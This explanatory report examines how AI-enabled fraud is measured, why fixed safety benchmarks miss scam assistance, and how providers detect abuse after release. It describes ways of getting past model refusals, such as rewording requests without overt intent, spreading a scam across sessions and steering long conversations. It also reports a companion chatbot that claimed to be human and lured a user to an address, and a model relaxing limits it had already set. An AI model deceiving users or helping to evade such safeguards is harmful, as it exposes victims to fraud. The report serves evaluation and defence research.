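But AI may not have caused those losses. A gang that translated its messages with ChatGPT might have stolen nearly as much with an older translation program or a bilingual worker. To estimate the effect of AI, researchers would need to know how much the same gangs would have taken without it, and they can't learn that from victims' complaints.

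Complaints of this kind also miss most harm from chatbots that exploit their own users. Someone who spends too much on a companion chatbot that flatters them may have no crime to report. The death of Thongbue Wongbandue, who was on his way to meet a chatbot, would not add to a total of stolen money.

### Why one year shows no trend

The FBI did not use the AI label in its figures for 2023 or 2024, so the $893 million cannot show whether AI-related fraud is rising or how fast. Next year's figure will allow a comparison, but the number of labelled complaints could rise even if criminals use AI no more than before, for example because news reports make more victims suspect it.

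Such changes are hard to interpret in older complaint categories too. Phishing complaints from people aged 60 and over rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 23,252 in 2024, while those from people of all ages fell by about a third. Scammers may have started targeting older people more, or more older people may have started reporting phishing or giving their age. The totals alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

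Growth in ordinary fraud is not good evidence about AI either. Losses to government impersonation nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025, rising by $392 million, but only $7 million of the 2025 losses were labeled as involving AI. Victims may not have noticed when AI was used, for example to produce a convincing synthetic voice, or the gangs may have hired more people.

Investigators could produce a more useful series by checking a random sample of complaints in the same way every year. They could look for recordings, ask providers whether the scammers had accounts, and classify each case as confirmed, possible or unlikely. This would cost much more than searching complaints for references to AI, but it would be much harder to attribute a rise in confirmed cases to publicity.

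### The $6.3 billion estimate

Many victims never file a complaint, so true losses are probably higher than reported losses. The July update to the Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) estimates that AI-enabled crime cost $6.3 billion in 2025. The federation, a consumer advocacy group, multiplied the FBI's figure of $893 million by 7.1 to get this estimate. It used the same multiplier to estimate the cost of all online scams and crimes at $148.2 billion.

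The multiplier comes from a fraud survey that about 51,200 American adults answered in late 2017. Morgan (2021), in *Financial Fraud in the United States, 2017*, found that 14% of victims had reported the fraud to the police, which implies about seven victims for every report.

That calculation works for the number of victims, but it works for total losses only if people who report lose the same amount on average as people who don't. In the survey, victims who went to the police had lost an average of $3,440, and the others an average of $700. Out of 100 victims, the 14 who reported would have lost about $48,000 in total and the other 86 about $60,000, for a true total of about $108,000. Multiplying the reported losses by 7.1 gives $342,000, more than three times the true total.

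Across the whole survey, victims who told the police accounted for about 45% of the money lost. This implies a multiplier of about 2.2 instead of 7.1, which would put AI-related losses at about $2 billion. The Consumer Federation of America acknowledges that people with larger losses may be more likely to report, but says no established national estimate measures the difference. The table of reported and unreported losses in Morgan's report provides at least a rough estimate.

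The lower multiplier has serious weaknesses too. The survey left out businesses, capped the largest losses to protect people's privacy, and found too few victims of investment fraud to analyse them separately. The typical victim in the survey lost $200, often on a product or service that never arrived. The FBI's AI-related investment complaints averaged $145,000, and nobody knows whether people who lose that much report at the same rate as the survey's victims.

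Reporting to the police is also different from filing a complaint with the FBI's IC3. Only 10% of victims in the survey had contacted any of a group of federal agencies that included IC3, the FTC and the tax authority. The share who filed with IC3 was therefore probably well below 14%, which would make the true multiplier higher. This error is in the opposite direction from the one about money, and the survey doesn't show which is larger.

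Neither multiplier corrects for mistakes in the AI label. Both estimate unreported losses, on the assumption that people who didn't complain would have mentioned AI as often as people who complained did. Even $6.3 billion could be too low if most victims of AI-assisted fraud file complaints that never mention AI, and $2 billion could be too high if many of the labelled complaints were about imaginary AI trading systems.

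The federation calls its overall estimate a floor and tests how it would change with a multiplier of five or ten. That range excludes the 2.2 implied by its own main source. The FTC's estimate for older adults, which the federation also cites, gives a better idea of the uncertainty. Older people reported losing $2.4 billion to fraud in 2024, and the FTC put their true losses between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion, or about four to 34 times as much.

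Figures from other countries confirm that much fraud goes unreported, although those the federation cites cover all fraud, not just fraud that uses AI. In the official crime survey for England and Wales, victims had reported about 15% of fraud incidents to the police or to Action Fraud, the national reporting service. Like the 14% in the American survey, this is a share of incidents rather than of money lost.

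Australia's consumer regulator has estimated unreported losses more directly. It compared reports to its Scamwatch website with national surveys and with losses recorded by banks and payment companies. It found that Scamwatch had received reports of less than 13% of the money lost, so the true total was about eight times the reported one. This is the best support for a multiplier as large as the federation's, but it depends on how often Australians report to Scamwatch, and Americans may report to the FBI's website more or less often.

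## Why fixed safety tests miss these harms

Figures on fraud losses arrive a year or more after the thefts, while AI companies have results from fixed safety tests before they release a model. A model can do very well on these tests and still be useful to scammers every day.

### How a test is built and scored

Testers begin with a list of harmful requests. AdvBench, a widely used list from 2023, has 520. The testers send each request to the model, and a judge decides whether the answer counts as harmful. The result is the attack success rate:

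attack success rate = requests fulfilled ÷ n

Here n is the number of requests on the list. A model that fulfils 26 of the 520 has an attack success rate of 5%.

The judge can be a person, but it is usually software. The simplest kind searches the answer for refusal phrases and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. Other judges are classifiers trained to recognise harmful text, or large language models given written instructions. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Of these, 66 reported an attack success rate, but only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the judging software.

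The choice of judge can change a safety test's result. Wan and colleagues attacked two older Llama models with requests based on AdvBench, then had eight software judges assess the same set of answers. One of the researchers also labelled the answers by hand. The table shows the human labels and the results from the two judges that disagreed most about which model was safer.

| Judge | Attack success rate, Llama 2 | Attack success rate, Llama 3 |
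|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier failed to flag many of Llama 3's answers to requests for fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI's filter flagged some of Llama 3's refusals as harmful, mostly because they mentioned bombs or other weapons. One person's labels are an imperfect standard, and the gap between the models under the HarmBench classifier could be due to chance. But a company could still make its model look better or worse just by choosing a different classifier.

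Translation, the task scammers most often want, is hard for safety-test judges to score. OpenAI traced a low score for hateful content in its GPT-5.5 tests to requests to translate hateful text. OpenAI's rules allow those translations, so the judge had counted permitted answers as failures.

### From a success rate to expected harm

The harm a model does in use depends on how often people try to misuse it, how often they succeed and how much damage each success does. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, combine these for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the same calculation works for fraud:

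expected harm = the sum of N × P × h over all kinds of use

N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. To find out how much harm AI adds, Anterola and colleagues subtract the harm that would have happened without it.

Suppose scammers send a model two kinds of requests. Some openly ask for a scam script, and others ask it to translate a friendly message meant for a target. The numbers in the table are invented. "Added loss" is the average extra money victims lose for each request the model fulfils.

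| Request | Number a year | Share fulfilled | Added loss per fulfilled request | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a scam script | 1,000 | 1% | $50 | $500 |
| Translate a friendly message | 1,000,000 | 100% | $0.50 | $500,000 |

A fixed test of openly harmful requests would give this model an attack success rate of 1%. If the company halved that rate, victims' losses would fall by only $250 out of $500,500, or 0.05%. The test would leave out the translation requests because nothing about them looks harmful.

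The actual loss added by translation could be much smaller than in this example, because a scammer can use another translation program. The attack success rate doesn't reflect that either.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, compare the attack success rate to the survival rate in a medical trial. Doctors care about a trial's survival rate mainly because it may apply to future patients. Similarly, a success rate on 520 requests is useful as an estimate for some larger set of requests, which testers need to specify. If the 520 requests differ from the ones criminals send, the estimate may be precise and still be wrong for fraud.

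A distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was tested on and the cases it handles in use. *The Scales of Justitia* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from content filtering, in which detectors trained on existing collections of harmful text, many of them from social media, performed poorly on real people's conversations with chatbots.

Testers can partly correct for differences in how often each kind of harmful request occurs. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) multiply the share of requests a model fulfils by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxic language. The hateful or toxic requests were also almost three times as common as the self-harm requests in a collection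 of real chats. On these figures, a million ordinary queries would lead to about 11 harmful answers about self-harm and about 69 involving hate or toxic language.

This correction works only for requests that someone can recognise and count. A scammer's request for a compliment looks like anybody else's, so nobody knows how common such requests are. OpenAI's pre-release estimates for GPT-5.5 have the same limitation. They covered how often the model would produce prohibited content on a sample resembling real traffic, and prohibited content does not include translated compliments.

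Most safety tests also don't measure how severe a harm is. On a pass-or-fail test, an answer that helps steal $20 counts the same as one that helps steal somebody's savings. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail results. Only 36 distinguished between levels of harm, and only 14 of those included a principled reason for their levels.

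### Openly wicked wording

In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that the requests in AdvBench and HarmBench, another widely used list, rely heavily on words and phrases that make bad intentions obvious, such as "steal", "hack" and "without getting caught". A scammer can ask a model to translate a friendly message without using any such words.

When Golchin and Wetter removed the overt wording from the AdvBench requests, the average attack success rate across ten models rose from 3.86% to 87.54%. A language model judged the answers, so the exact figures depend partly on its judgement, but that alone probably doesn't explain such a large increase. The refusals evidently depended heavily on how the requests were phrased.

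Golchin and Wetter also found that many AdvBench requests are near-duplicates. They measured how similar each request was to every other, on a scale where 1 means identical. At a threshold of 0.95, over 45% of the requests matched another one, and at 0.99, over 11% did. At 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench requests were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school maths problems. HarmBench was much less repetitive, with 16% of its requests duplicated at that threshold.

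Repetition gives some requests too much weight. Suppose a list of 100 requests contains 40 versions of the same one, and a model refuses all 40 but fulfils 30 of the other 60. Its attack success rate is 30%. Counting the repeated request once leaves 61 requests, and the rate rises to 49%. Golchin and Wetter expect repetition to make models look safer, but repeating a request that the model fulfils could make it look less safe.

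Their evidence about the lists is stronger than their evidence about criminals. They based their description of real attacks on earlier security research and did not compare the lists with a sample of what criminals type. Some criminals may be blunt, particularly when they first try a chatbot. Both researchers also work for Labelbox, which sells data for training and testing AI.

The questions in a fixed test can be too mild as well as too blatant. According to *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), two Claude models with strong safety training answered more than 99.9% of the questions in a leading misuse dataset. Most of the questions were only loosely related to misuse and broke no provider's rules, so answering them did not show that the models were dangerous.

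### Old definitions of harm

Researchers who reuse a red-teaming dataset also reuse its creators' decisions about what counts as harm. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who had created their own datasets and 10 who had reused existing ones.

People who reused datasets generally kept the original harm categories, but made new choices when they took only part of a list. One person concentrated on illegal activities because he considered them more serious than fake news about celebrities. That ranking may be reasonable for one project, but anyone who later reuses his selection inherits it.

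Some people did correct what they found. One removed 100 copyright requests from HarmBench because he disagreed with its creators' labels. But Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that people rarely challenged a definition of harm after adopting it. None of the 22 had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computer science. A fraud investigator or someone who helps older victims might have pointed out that messages useful to scammers often look friendly.

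People reused lists because few datasets were available when some of them began, and because using the same list let them compare their results fairly with years of earlier scores. A new list might represent fraud better, but it would not allow that direct comparison.

The interviews give little information about tests inside AI companies, because 15 of the 22 people interviewed were PhD students and only three worked in industry. The review by Wan and colleagues found the same pattern in published research, where 53 of 76 papers reused an existing set of risk categories. But the two studies share lead authors, so they are not fully independent.

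### A friendship of 200 messages

A scammer might use a language model to write 200 messages to a widower over six weeks. At first the scammer asks about his garden and his late wife. Later the scammer wishes him good night, describes a walk by the sea and mentions an aunt who is clever with investments, but never asks for money. Then another member of the scammer's gang takes over the conversation and steals $50,000 through a fake investment platform.

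Suppose a tester adds the 200 requests to a fixed test, and a judge scores each answer separately. Every answer is harmless by itself, so the attack success rate is 0 ÷ 200, or 0%. If the tester counts complete frauds instead of answers, the model helped with the only fraud in the test, and the rate is 1 ÷ 1, or 100%.

Making the judge flag individual messages more readily would not solve the problem. Suppose it then wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. If these errors are independent, a real couple who exchange 200 messages have an 87% chance of at least one false alarm.

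A judge that reads all 200 messages together has a better chance of catching the scam. It might notice that the invented friend's age changes, or that the conversation keeps returning to the aunt. But until someone mentions money, a real friend could have sent the same messages. The conversation may not contain the decisive facts, such as the friend being invented or the gang writing to dozens of other people. This helps explain why content filters that read seven-day romance-baiting conversations flagged none of them for the scam itself.

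Criminals can also spread the work over many sessions, so the model never receives the whole conversation. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* identifies this as a general weakness of tests that send one openly harmful request at a time. A scammer may do this without trying to avoid detection, by opening a new chat whenever he needs a translation.

Nineteen of the 22 people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed tested only single requests and answers, not conversations. But companies have started to test longer exchanges. For Claude Fable 5.1, a 2026 model, Anthropic's policy experts described invented users and their aims, and another Claude model played those users in conversation.

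The results depend heavily on whether a test scores single requests or whole conversations. Without the standing instructions that Anthropic adds in its own chat product, Fable 5.1 gave harmless answers to 99.30% of single requests about suicide and self-harm, but it behaved appropriately throughout in only 60% (±14 percentage points) of whole conversations on those subjects. In the chat product, the figure for whole conversations was 94%.

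The gap between 99.30% and 60% could arise without the model getting steadily worse as it talked, because the conversations were designed to be difficult and one bad reply was enough to fail. If each of ten replies had a 95% chance of being appropriate, about 60% of conversations would pass. But Anthropic's reviewers also noticed that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set, which can't be detected with a single request.

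These simulated users gradually steer the model towards something harmful. The widower's false friend needs only more friendly messages, so even a good test of long conversations could miss this case unless its designers thought to include it.

### The voice and the victim

A fixed, text-only test cannot measure harm that comes from a voice. The sentence "Mum, I've had an accident and I need your help" could be a line from a school play. It becomes dangerous when software speaks it in the voice of somebody's daughter, but a judge reading a transcript sees the same words in both cases. A better test would be trying to clone someone's voice without permission, as Consumer Reports did.

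Most fixed tests also end with the model's answer, before it reaches a victim. The harm from the same system can vary greatly depending on who answers the phone. For example, warnings greatly affected how many volunteers disclosed secrets to ViKing, but a test that checked only whether the language model agreed to make the calls would not have measured this effect.

Tests that leave out the victim can overstate a model's danger as well as understate it. One person Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed said that successful attacks on safeguards "aren't always as harmful as they seem", because the answer may be useless in practice. For example, a model may comply with a request for a scam email but write one so clumsy that nobody would reply. Researchers need human participants to measure persuasion, as in the experiments in which volunteers received scam emails or judged recorded calls.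 Those experiments cost far more than sending a list of requests to a model, and they cannot ethically reproduce the theft.

### Rare failures and susceptible people

Safety tests typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out. If each query has the same chance p of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer in n queries is:

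1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a harmful answer occurs once in 100,000 queries. A test with 1,000 queries has only about a 1% chance of finding it. A service that handles 100 million such queries a day would produce about 1,000 harmful answers daily.

Even a perfect score therefore leaves some uncertainty. If a model refuses all 520 requests in AdvBench, and those requests are a random sample of openly harmful ones, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.6%. Repetition among the requests increases the uncertainty. After merging requests with a similarity above 0.9, Golchin and Wetter had only 207 left. A perfect score on 207 requests is compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.4%, at which a model would fulfil about 14,000 of every million similar requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests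 "does not establish reliability across settings".

Jones and colleagues developed a way to forecast rare failures from small tests. They estimate how likely each query is to produce a harmful answer, including queries the model refused in testing, and use the riskiest queries to predict the risk in a larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases involving misuse.

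Those forecasts concerned dangerous chemicals and biological substances, where a single answer could be catastrophic. They also assumed that later queries would resemble the test queries. Better forecasts of this kind would do little about a scammer's translation requests, because the model fulfills almost all of them, not just a rare few.

Standard tests can also miss a chatbot that harms only a few susceptible users, as Williams and colleagues found. The people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed tended to assess risk for a general population, without asking how it might differ for teenagers or older adults. Their choice of human judges could reinforce this, as one interviewee described his judges as well-educated graduates with a good understanding of English. Thongbue Wongbandue acted on a flirtatious chatbot's invitation to New York, which such judges might reasonably have treated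 as role play.

Safety tests often seem to neglect these groups. Yu and colleagues placed only five of their 210 benchmarks in a category for problems that specialists know well but safety tests rarely cover, including distribution shift and greater harm to vulnerable people. Companies do test for some kinds of vulnerability. Anthropic, for example, reports separate results for self-harm, eating disorders and child safety. But to find out whether a model treats a confused person worse than other users, testers would also have to give it the same request from both and compare the answers.

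### Leaked questions and changing opponents

A published test gradually becomes less useful because its questions can end up in the text companies use to train models. Yu and colleagues list this among the problems test designers should check for. A model that has seen AdvBench's 520 requests in training may have learned to refuse them without getting any better at recognising similar ones.

Training can also fit a model to a test without using its exact questions. If a company trains its model on thousands of blunt requests much like those in AdvBench, the model's score will improve on the kind of request that was already easiest to recognise. Golchin and Wetter think this is likely, because models from many companies relied on similar wording. But they did not examine the companies' private training data, so their evidence is indirect.

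A nearly perfect score may reflect leaked questions or real improvement, but either way the test can no longer distinguish a good model from a slightly better one. By the time of GPT-5, OpenAI's recent models scored almost perfectly on its standard test of prohibited content. The company has since used harder conversations based on real use. For GPT-5.6, it chose cases that its existing models were handling badly and warned that the error rates did not represent average traffic.

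Scammers change their methods too. One dataset creator told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that no collection of attacks could ever be fully representative, because the subject was "kind of a moving target". A list written in 2023 would have missed the fake recovery firms and dating personas that companies found three years later, unless its writers had predicted them.

A fixed test also usually stops when the model refuses, but a criminal can try again. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, someone who makes 50 attempts has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. The success rate a tester reports for the same model and request therefore depends on how many attempts the test allows.

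### What fixed tests do well

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that testers can compare attack success rates only if they use the same kind of requests, the same definition of success and the same number of attempts, along with a judge that measures what they care about. A fixed test makes most of this much easier. If one model fulfils 2% of the requests on a list and another fulfils 20% under the same conditions, the second is clearly easier to misuse in the ways the list covers.

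Fixed tests can also show when a new model is worse than an old one. Without its usual standing instructions, Claude Fable 5.1 gave harmless answers to 94.67% of Anthropic's single harmful requests, compared with 96.34% for Claude Opus 5. The test covered 16 subjects in seven languages, so Anthropic could trace most of the difference to requests about illegal drugs. The model tended to refuse these requests but then add related practical details. It scored 99.53% with the instructions used in Anthropic's chat product.

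Refusing blunt requests probably also discourages some casual misuse. The ten models that Golchin and Wetter tested refused about 96% of AdvBench requests in their original wording, so a person who asks directly for help with a crime usually has to try something else. Researchers who studied automated scam calls and manipulative chatbots had to get around refusals before they could begin. Getting around them takes time and some skill, but nobody has measured how many would-be scammers give up.

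A low attack success rate is only valuable if the model remains useful, since a model that refused every request would score 0%. Anthropic also gives its models harmless requests on the same sensitive subjects and counts how many they refuse. Fable 5.1 refused none of them without the standing instructions and 0.34% in the chat product.

The same trade-off limits what a company can do about the 200-message friendship. Suppose one in every 10,000 requests for a friendly message comes from a scammer. A model that refused them all would refuse 9,999 requests from other people for each one from a scammer, who could still write the message himself.

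## Finding new kinds of abuse after release

A scammer's friendly message may look harmless by itself, but the rest of the conversation, or similar messages from other accounts, can reveal the scam. Researchers are building detectors that analyze whole conversations, and providers employ investigators who look for patterns across accounts.

### Predicting where a scam call is heading

*Vishing-Tactics-Bench* (Lee, Sul and colleagues, 2026) follows a scam call as it develops. The scammer builds trust, applies pressure and asks for personal information or money, sometimes while keeping the victim away from family, the bank or the police. After each of the scammer's turns, a forecasting model estimates how likely the scammer is to ask for information, and separately for money, within the next one, three or five turns. The distinction matters because blocking a payment doesn't stop a victim from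 reading out a password.

A language model wrote all 5,645 calls in the study, which are in Chinese and average about six scammer turns each. Four-fifths of the calls were for training and the rest for testing. A small model trained on these calls was the best at predicting requests for money. Given one call in which the scammer went on to ask for money and one in which he didn't, it rated the first call as riskier about 92% of the time. GPT-4.1-mini, a general-purpose model without this training, did so 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

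A forecast is useful only if it comes early enough. The researchers set each model's alarm to go off in no more than 10% of the calls in which the scammer never asked for money. At that setting, the small model gave a warning at least one turn before the request for money in 30 of the 40 test calls in which the scammer had asked for information first. A version of GPT-4.1-mini with extra training did so in only about seven of those 40 calls. However, it gave an equally early warning in 25 of the 27 calls in which the scammer asked for money without asking for information, so the best model may depend on the type of scam.

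Every call in the test is a scam, so the 10% doesn't measure how the models handle honest calls. A real bank employee may also mention a suspicious payment and ask security questions, and nobody knows how often these models would mistake that for a theft in progress. Lee and colleagues assume that another system has already identified the call as a scam, but identifying it may be the harder task.

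The invented calls may also differ from real ones. The scammers ask for money in only 6.4% of calls, and in only 28.7% of the fake kidnappings, although the aim of that scam is to get a ransom. The labels are uncertain too. Two language models labelled the scammer's tactic in each turn and agreed almost perfectly. Two people who relabelled about a tenth of the test calls agreed much less closely, so the models' close agreement may come from labelling habits that people don't share.

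### Rules for a model's internal activity

As a language model processes text, it computes large sets of numbers, called activations, that determine what it writes next. In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) trained a small detector to recognise 23 elements of behaviour from these numbers, such as making a threat, posing as a human or telling the user to send something. They then wrote rules that combine these elements.

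The romance-scam rule applies when the model has used emotional language, has tried to build trust or pose as a human, and has either mentioned a means of payment or told the user to do something, such as buy, send or go somewhere. These three conditions can be met at different points in the conversation, so no single message has to look suspicious. As written, the rule also fits the chatbot that flirted with Thongbue Wongbandue, told him it was real and gave him an address in New York, but it could also fit an innocent love letter that ends with an invitation to dinner.

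Written rules are useful against new kinds of abuse because a provider can add one without retraining anything, as long as the detector already recognises the elements the rule needs. But someone has to notice and describe the abuse first.

Rozenfeld and colleagues tested GAVEL on nine kinds of misuse, three of them scams, in conversations of 7 to 18 exchanges. For each kind, they also used 500 harmless conversations on closely related subjects. The table gives the average of the share of scams a detector caught and the share of harmless conversations it did not flag. A detector that flagged nothing would score 50%.

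| Detector | Tax scam | Romance-baiting | Online shopping scam |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | 92% | 100% | 95% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 99% | 94% | 94% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Perspective | 49% | 50% | 59% |

Llama Guard was far better at detecting romance-baiting in Rozenfeld and colleagues' study than its previous version was in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. The newer version may be better, but the conversations it was tested on also included the exploitation that follows the courtship, while the earlier ones stopped before anyone asked for money.

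GAVEL's scores are probably too favourable. The same model, GPT-4.1, wrote both the sentences used to train the detector and the conversations used to test it, and the researchers chose the rules to suit the scams they were testing. The false alarm rate for the online shopping rule also varies within the paper, from zero in the main results to 14% in a separate comparison of detector designs.

The false alarm rate on everyday conversations matters more to a provider. GAVEL wrongly flagged 8.8% of ordinary conversations from one public collection and 0.8% from another. If a service handled a million conversations a day, 1,000 of them scams, and the detector caught every scam, it would also flag about 88 harmless conversations for each scam at the higher rate. At the lower rate it would flag about eight, which reviewers might be able to handle.

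GAVEL did show promise on a problem closer to that of chatbots exploiting their own users. The researchers created conversations in which a chatbot slipped self-promotion into medical advice. GAVEL caught 73% of them, while GPT-4, reading the text, caught 24%.

The method adds less than 1% to the model's response time, though Rozenfeld and colleagues tested it only on fairly small models. Reading activations also seems to work on large ones. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) caught 93.1% of harmful test passages this way, compared with 72.7% for a second language model that read the text. But their detector looks for hacking, which tends to leave more distinctive traces than a fraudster's small talk. They also trained it on more than a million labelled examples, and nobody has a comparable collection of real romance scams.

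### Turning a new threat into training data

Another approach is to keep retraining the filter. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Sangfor, a Chinese security company, updates a small model that screens what people ask its customers' chatbots and what the chatbots answer. The system looks for harmful requests disguised in unfamiliar ways and for kinds of harm the filter has never been trained on.

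Sangfor's security staff collect examples from customers, their own tests, research papers and online forums. Software also compares each new conversation with the ten most similar examples in the training data and sets it aside if it is unusually different from all ten. Once the software has a group of at least 30 similar conversations, it sends the group to the staff, who decide whether it is a new threat, a harmless change in what people talk about, or noise. The system includes this human review partly because an attacker could otherwise feed it misleading examples.

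Once a person has confirmed the threat, several language models write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. For a new kind of harm, the harmless examples are deliberately similar to the harmful ones, because otherwise the filter might learn to block the whole subject. When the threat was help with gambling, for instance, the harmless examples included requests for material that discourages gambling.

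The system then checks the examples' format and labels, and runs the current filter on each one eight times. It keeps every example that the filter gets wrong or is unsure about, along with some of the easy ones. Training the new filter on only the hard examples made it worse, perhaps because it forgot what the old one had learned.

Finally, the system trains a new filter on all the examples kept so far and scores it out of 100. The score falls when the filter misses harmful requests or flags harmless ones. Sangfor deploys the new filter if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than five points on any earlier one. If the score is below 90, the system writes more examples. For results in between, it does another round of training. After two failures, a person takes over.

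The whole cycle takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. Sangfor's staff used to need 40 to 90 hours for each threat. In the gambling case, the updated filter caught 99% of harmful requests, up from 43%, and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless ones, down from 18%. Between April and June 2026, the system produced deployable updates for 14 of 15 new threats.

Sangfor sells the filter, two of the researchers work there, and the first author did the work as an intern. "14 of 15" means that the updates passed Sangfor's own thresholds, and the paper doesn't measure how much abuse continued afterwards. The results have some outside support, because the final filter scored between 92 and 97 on three sets of attacks that the researchers reproduced from other teams' published methods.

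The one failure was on an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that write the examples are weak in such languages. This gap is worrying for fraud prevention, since machine translation lets scammers reach small immigrant communities in their own languages.

None of the six threats that Ming and colleagues describe in detail is a scam on an individual, and the system handles only single requests or single exchanges. It would probably also miss the messages that romance scammers need, because it looks for conversations unlike anything in its training data, and a compliment or a question about someone's garden resembles much of that data.

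### How providers look for abuse

AI companies already run several kinds of detector at once. Anthropic uses versions of its own model as classifiers, each checking for a particular kind of harm during conversations, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists, human review and user reports.

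Abuse can also show up as a pattern across accounts. *Clio* (2024) describes an Anthropic system that summarises conversations and groups similar ones. One group consisted of requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. A single request like this would not be suspicious, but Anthropic's staff investigated the accounts and found coordinated abuse. A scam gang might leave a similar pattern if dozens of its workers used the same invented life story.

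OpenAI also has a team of analysts, investigators and security engineers to find new kinds of abuse, and its staff proactively search for accounts that people could be using for fraud. A case often starts with information that one company has and another lacks. In the Cambodian case that OpenAI published in July 2026, the first lead came from WhatsApp. A messaging service can see which accounts contact many strangers and which ones people report, while OpenAI can see the drafts, translations and staff notices that scammers produce with ChatGPT.

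OpenAI used the lead to identify a network of accounts. It banned them, took steps to make it harder for the same people to return, and passed what it calls "indicators" to other companies and the authorities. These are details, such as web addresses, phone numbers or account names, that help others recognise the group for as long as it keeps using them.

Ordinary users can report abuse too, but their reports help only if the company acts on them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested OpenAI's European reporting form with an account posing as a 13-year-old girl. Its report, *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, concerns content about self-harm and eating disorders, so it doesn't show how OpenAI handles reports of fraud.

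Outsiders can sometimes look for new kinds of abuse themselves. OpenAI lets people build custom versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, and publish them in a store. Researchers collected more than 750,000 of these over eight months and found thousands that broke OpenAI's rules, including some that sent users to malicious websites, according to *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026). This is a promising way to find chatbots built to exploit their users, since they have to be public, but it can't detect a scammer who uses ChatGPT privately to write messages.

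### What providers cannot see

Providers can't monitor downloaded models that criminals run privately. Detectors such as GAVEL don't help either, because whoever runs the model decides whether to switch them on.

Companies that run commercial services see more of the abuse, but OpenAI has found that malicious activity is rarely limited to one platform. A company might therefore have too little evidence to act until another shares what it knows.

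Providers also rarely learn what happened to the victim, so the number of accounts they ban doesn't measure how much theft they prevented. A ban might stop a fraud the day before a victim sends $50,000, or it might only delay a gang for the ten minutes it takes to open another account.

### Public collections of incidents

Researchers can study harms across many companies using public collections of AI incidents, which are based largely on press reports. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs one of the largest. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor draws on a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day. Language models classify the stories as describing actual harm, describing a possible danger or being irrelevant, and also write the summaries.

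The OECD doesn't independently verify the stories, and acknowledges that they probably cover only a subset of incidents. Romance scams are likely to be badly under-represented, because many victims tell nobody. The monitor adds articles to an incident for only four days, and later ones are likely to appear as separate events, so a fraud reported when police announce it and again at trial could count twice. The monitor's output is also unclear, since the same page gives an average of about ten incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another.

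The automatic summaries can also mislead. The OECD entry *AI Voice Cloning Scams Cause Major Financial Losses in the US* attributes hundreds of millions of dollars in losses to voice cloning, citing the two American agencies that collect fraud complaints. But the FBI put losses from AI-related distress calls at just over $5 million in 2025, the first year it counted them. The summary seems to have attributed losses from a much broader category to voice cloning. The entry also treats a whole type of crime as one incident, so it counts the same as a single theft.

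Trends in these collections are hard to interpret. The AI Incident Database, a separate collection compiled from news coverage, listed more incidents in the first ten months of 2025 than in all of 2024, but TIME notes that the rise partly reflects greater media attention. The OECD has found that incidents are getting more coverage but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Neither finding shows whether the number of frauds has changed.

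The collections are more useful for discovering that a kind of abuse exists. One well-documented story about a new scam is enough for a company to add the scam to its tests, even if nobody knows how common it is. The OECD plans to accept reports directly and to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. The rulings and decisions would provide better evidence of what happened, but they usually come much later.

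### What companies have to report

AI companies do not seem to have a general duty to report each fraud they discover. US law does require online services to report child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* counts 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. Companies publish accounts of scam networks voluntarily, so each company chooses which cases to describe and when.

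The European Union's Digital Services Act comes closest to imposing a duty, by requiring online services to publish regular figures on the content they restrict and the accounts they suspend. These figures are a poor guide to fraud. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the company counts warnings to users as suspensions of service, and one piece of content can lead to several recorded actions.

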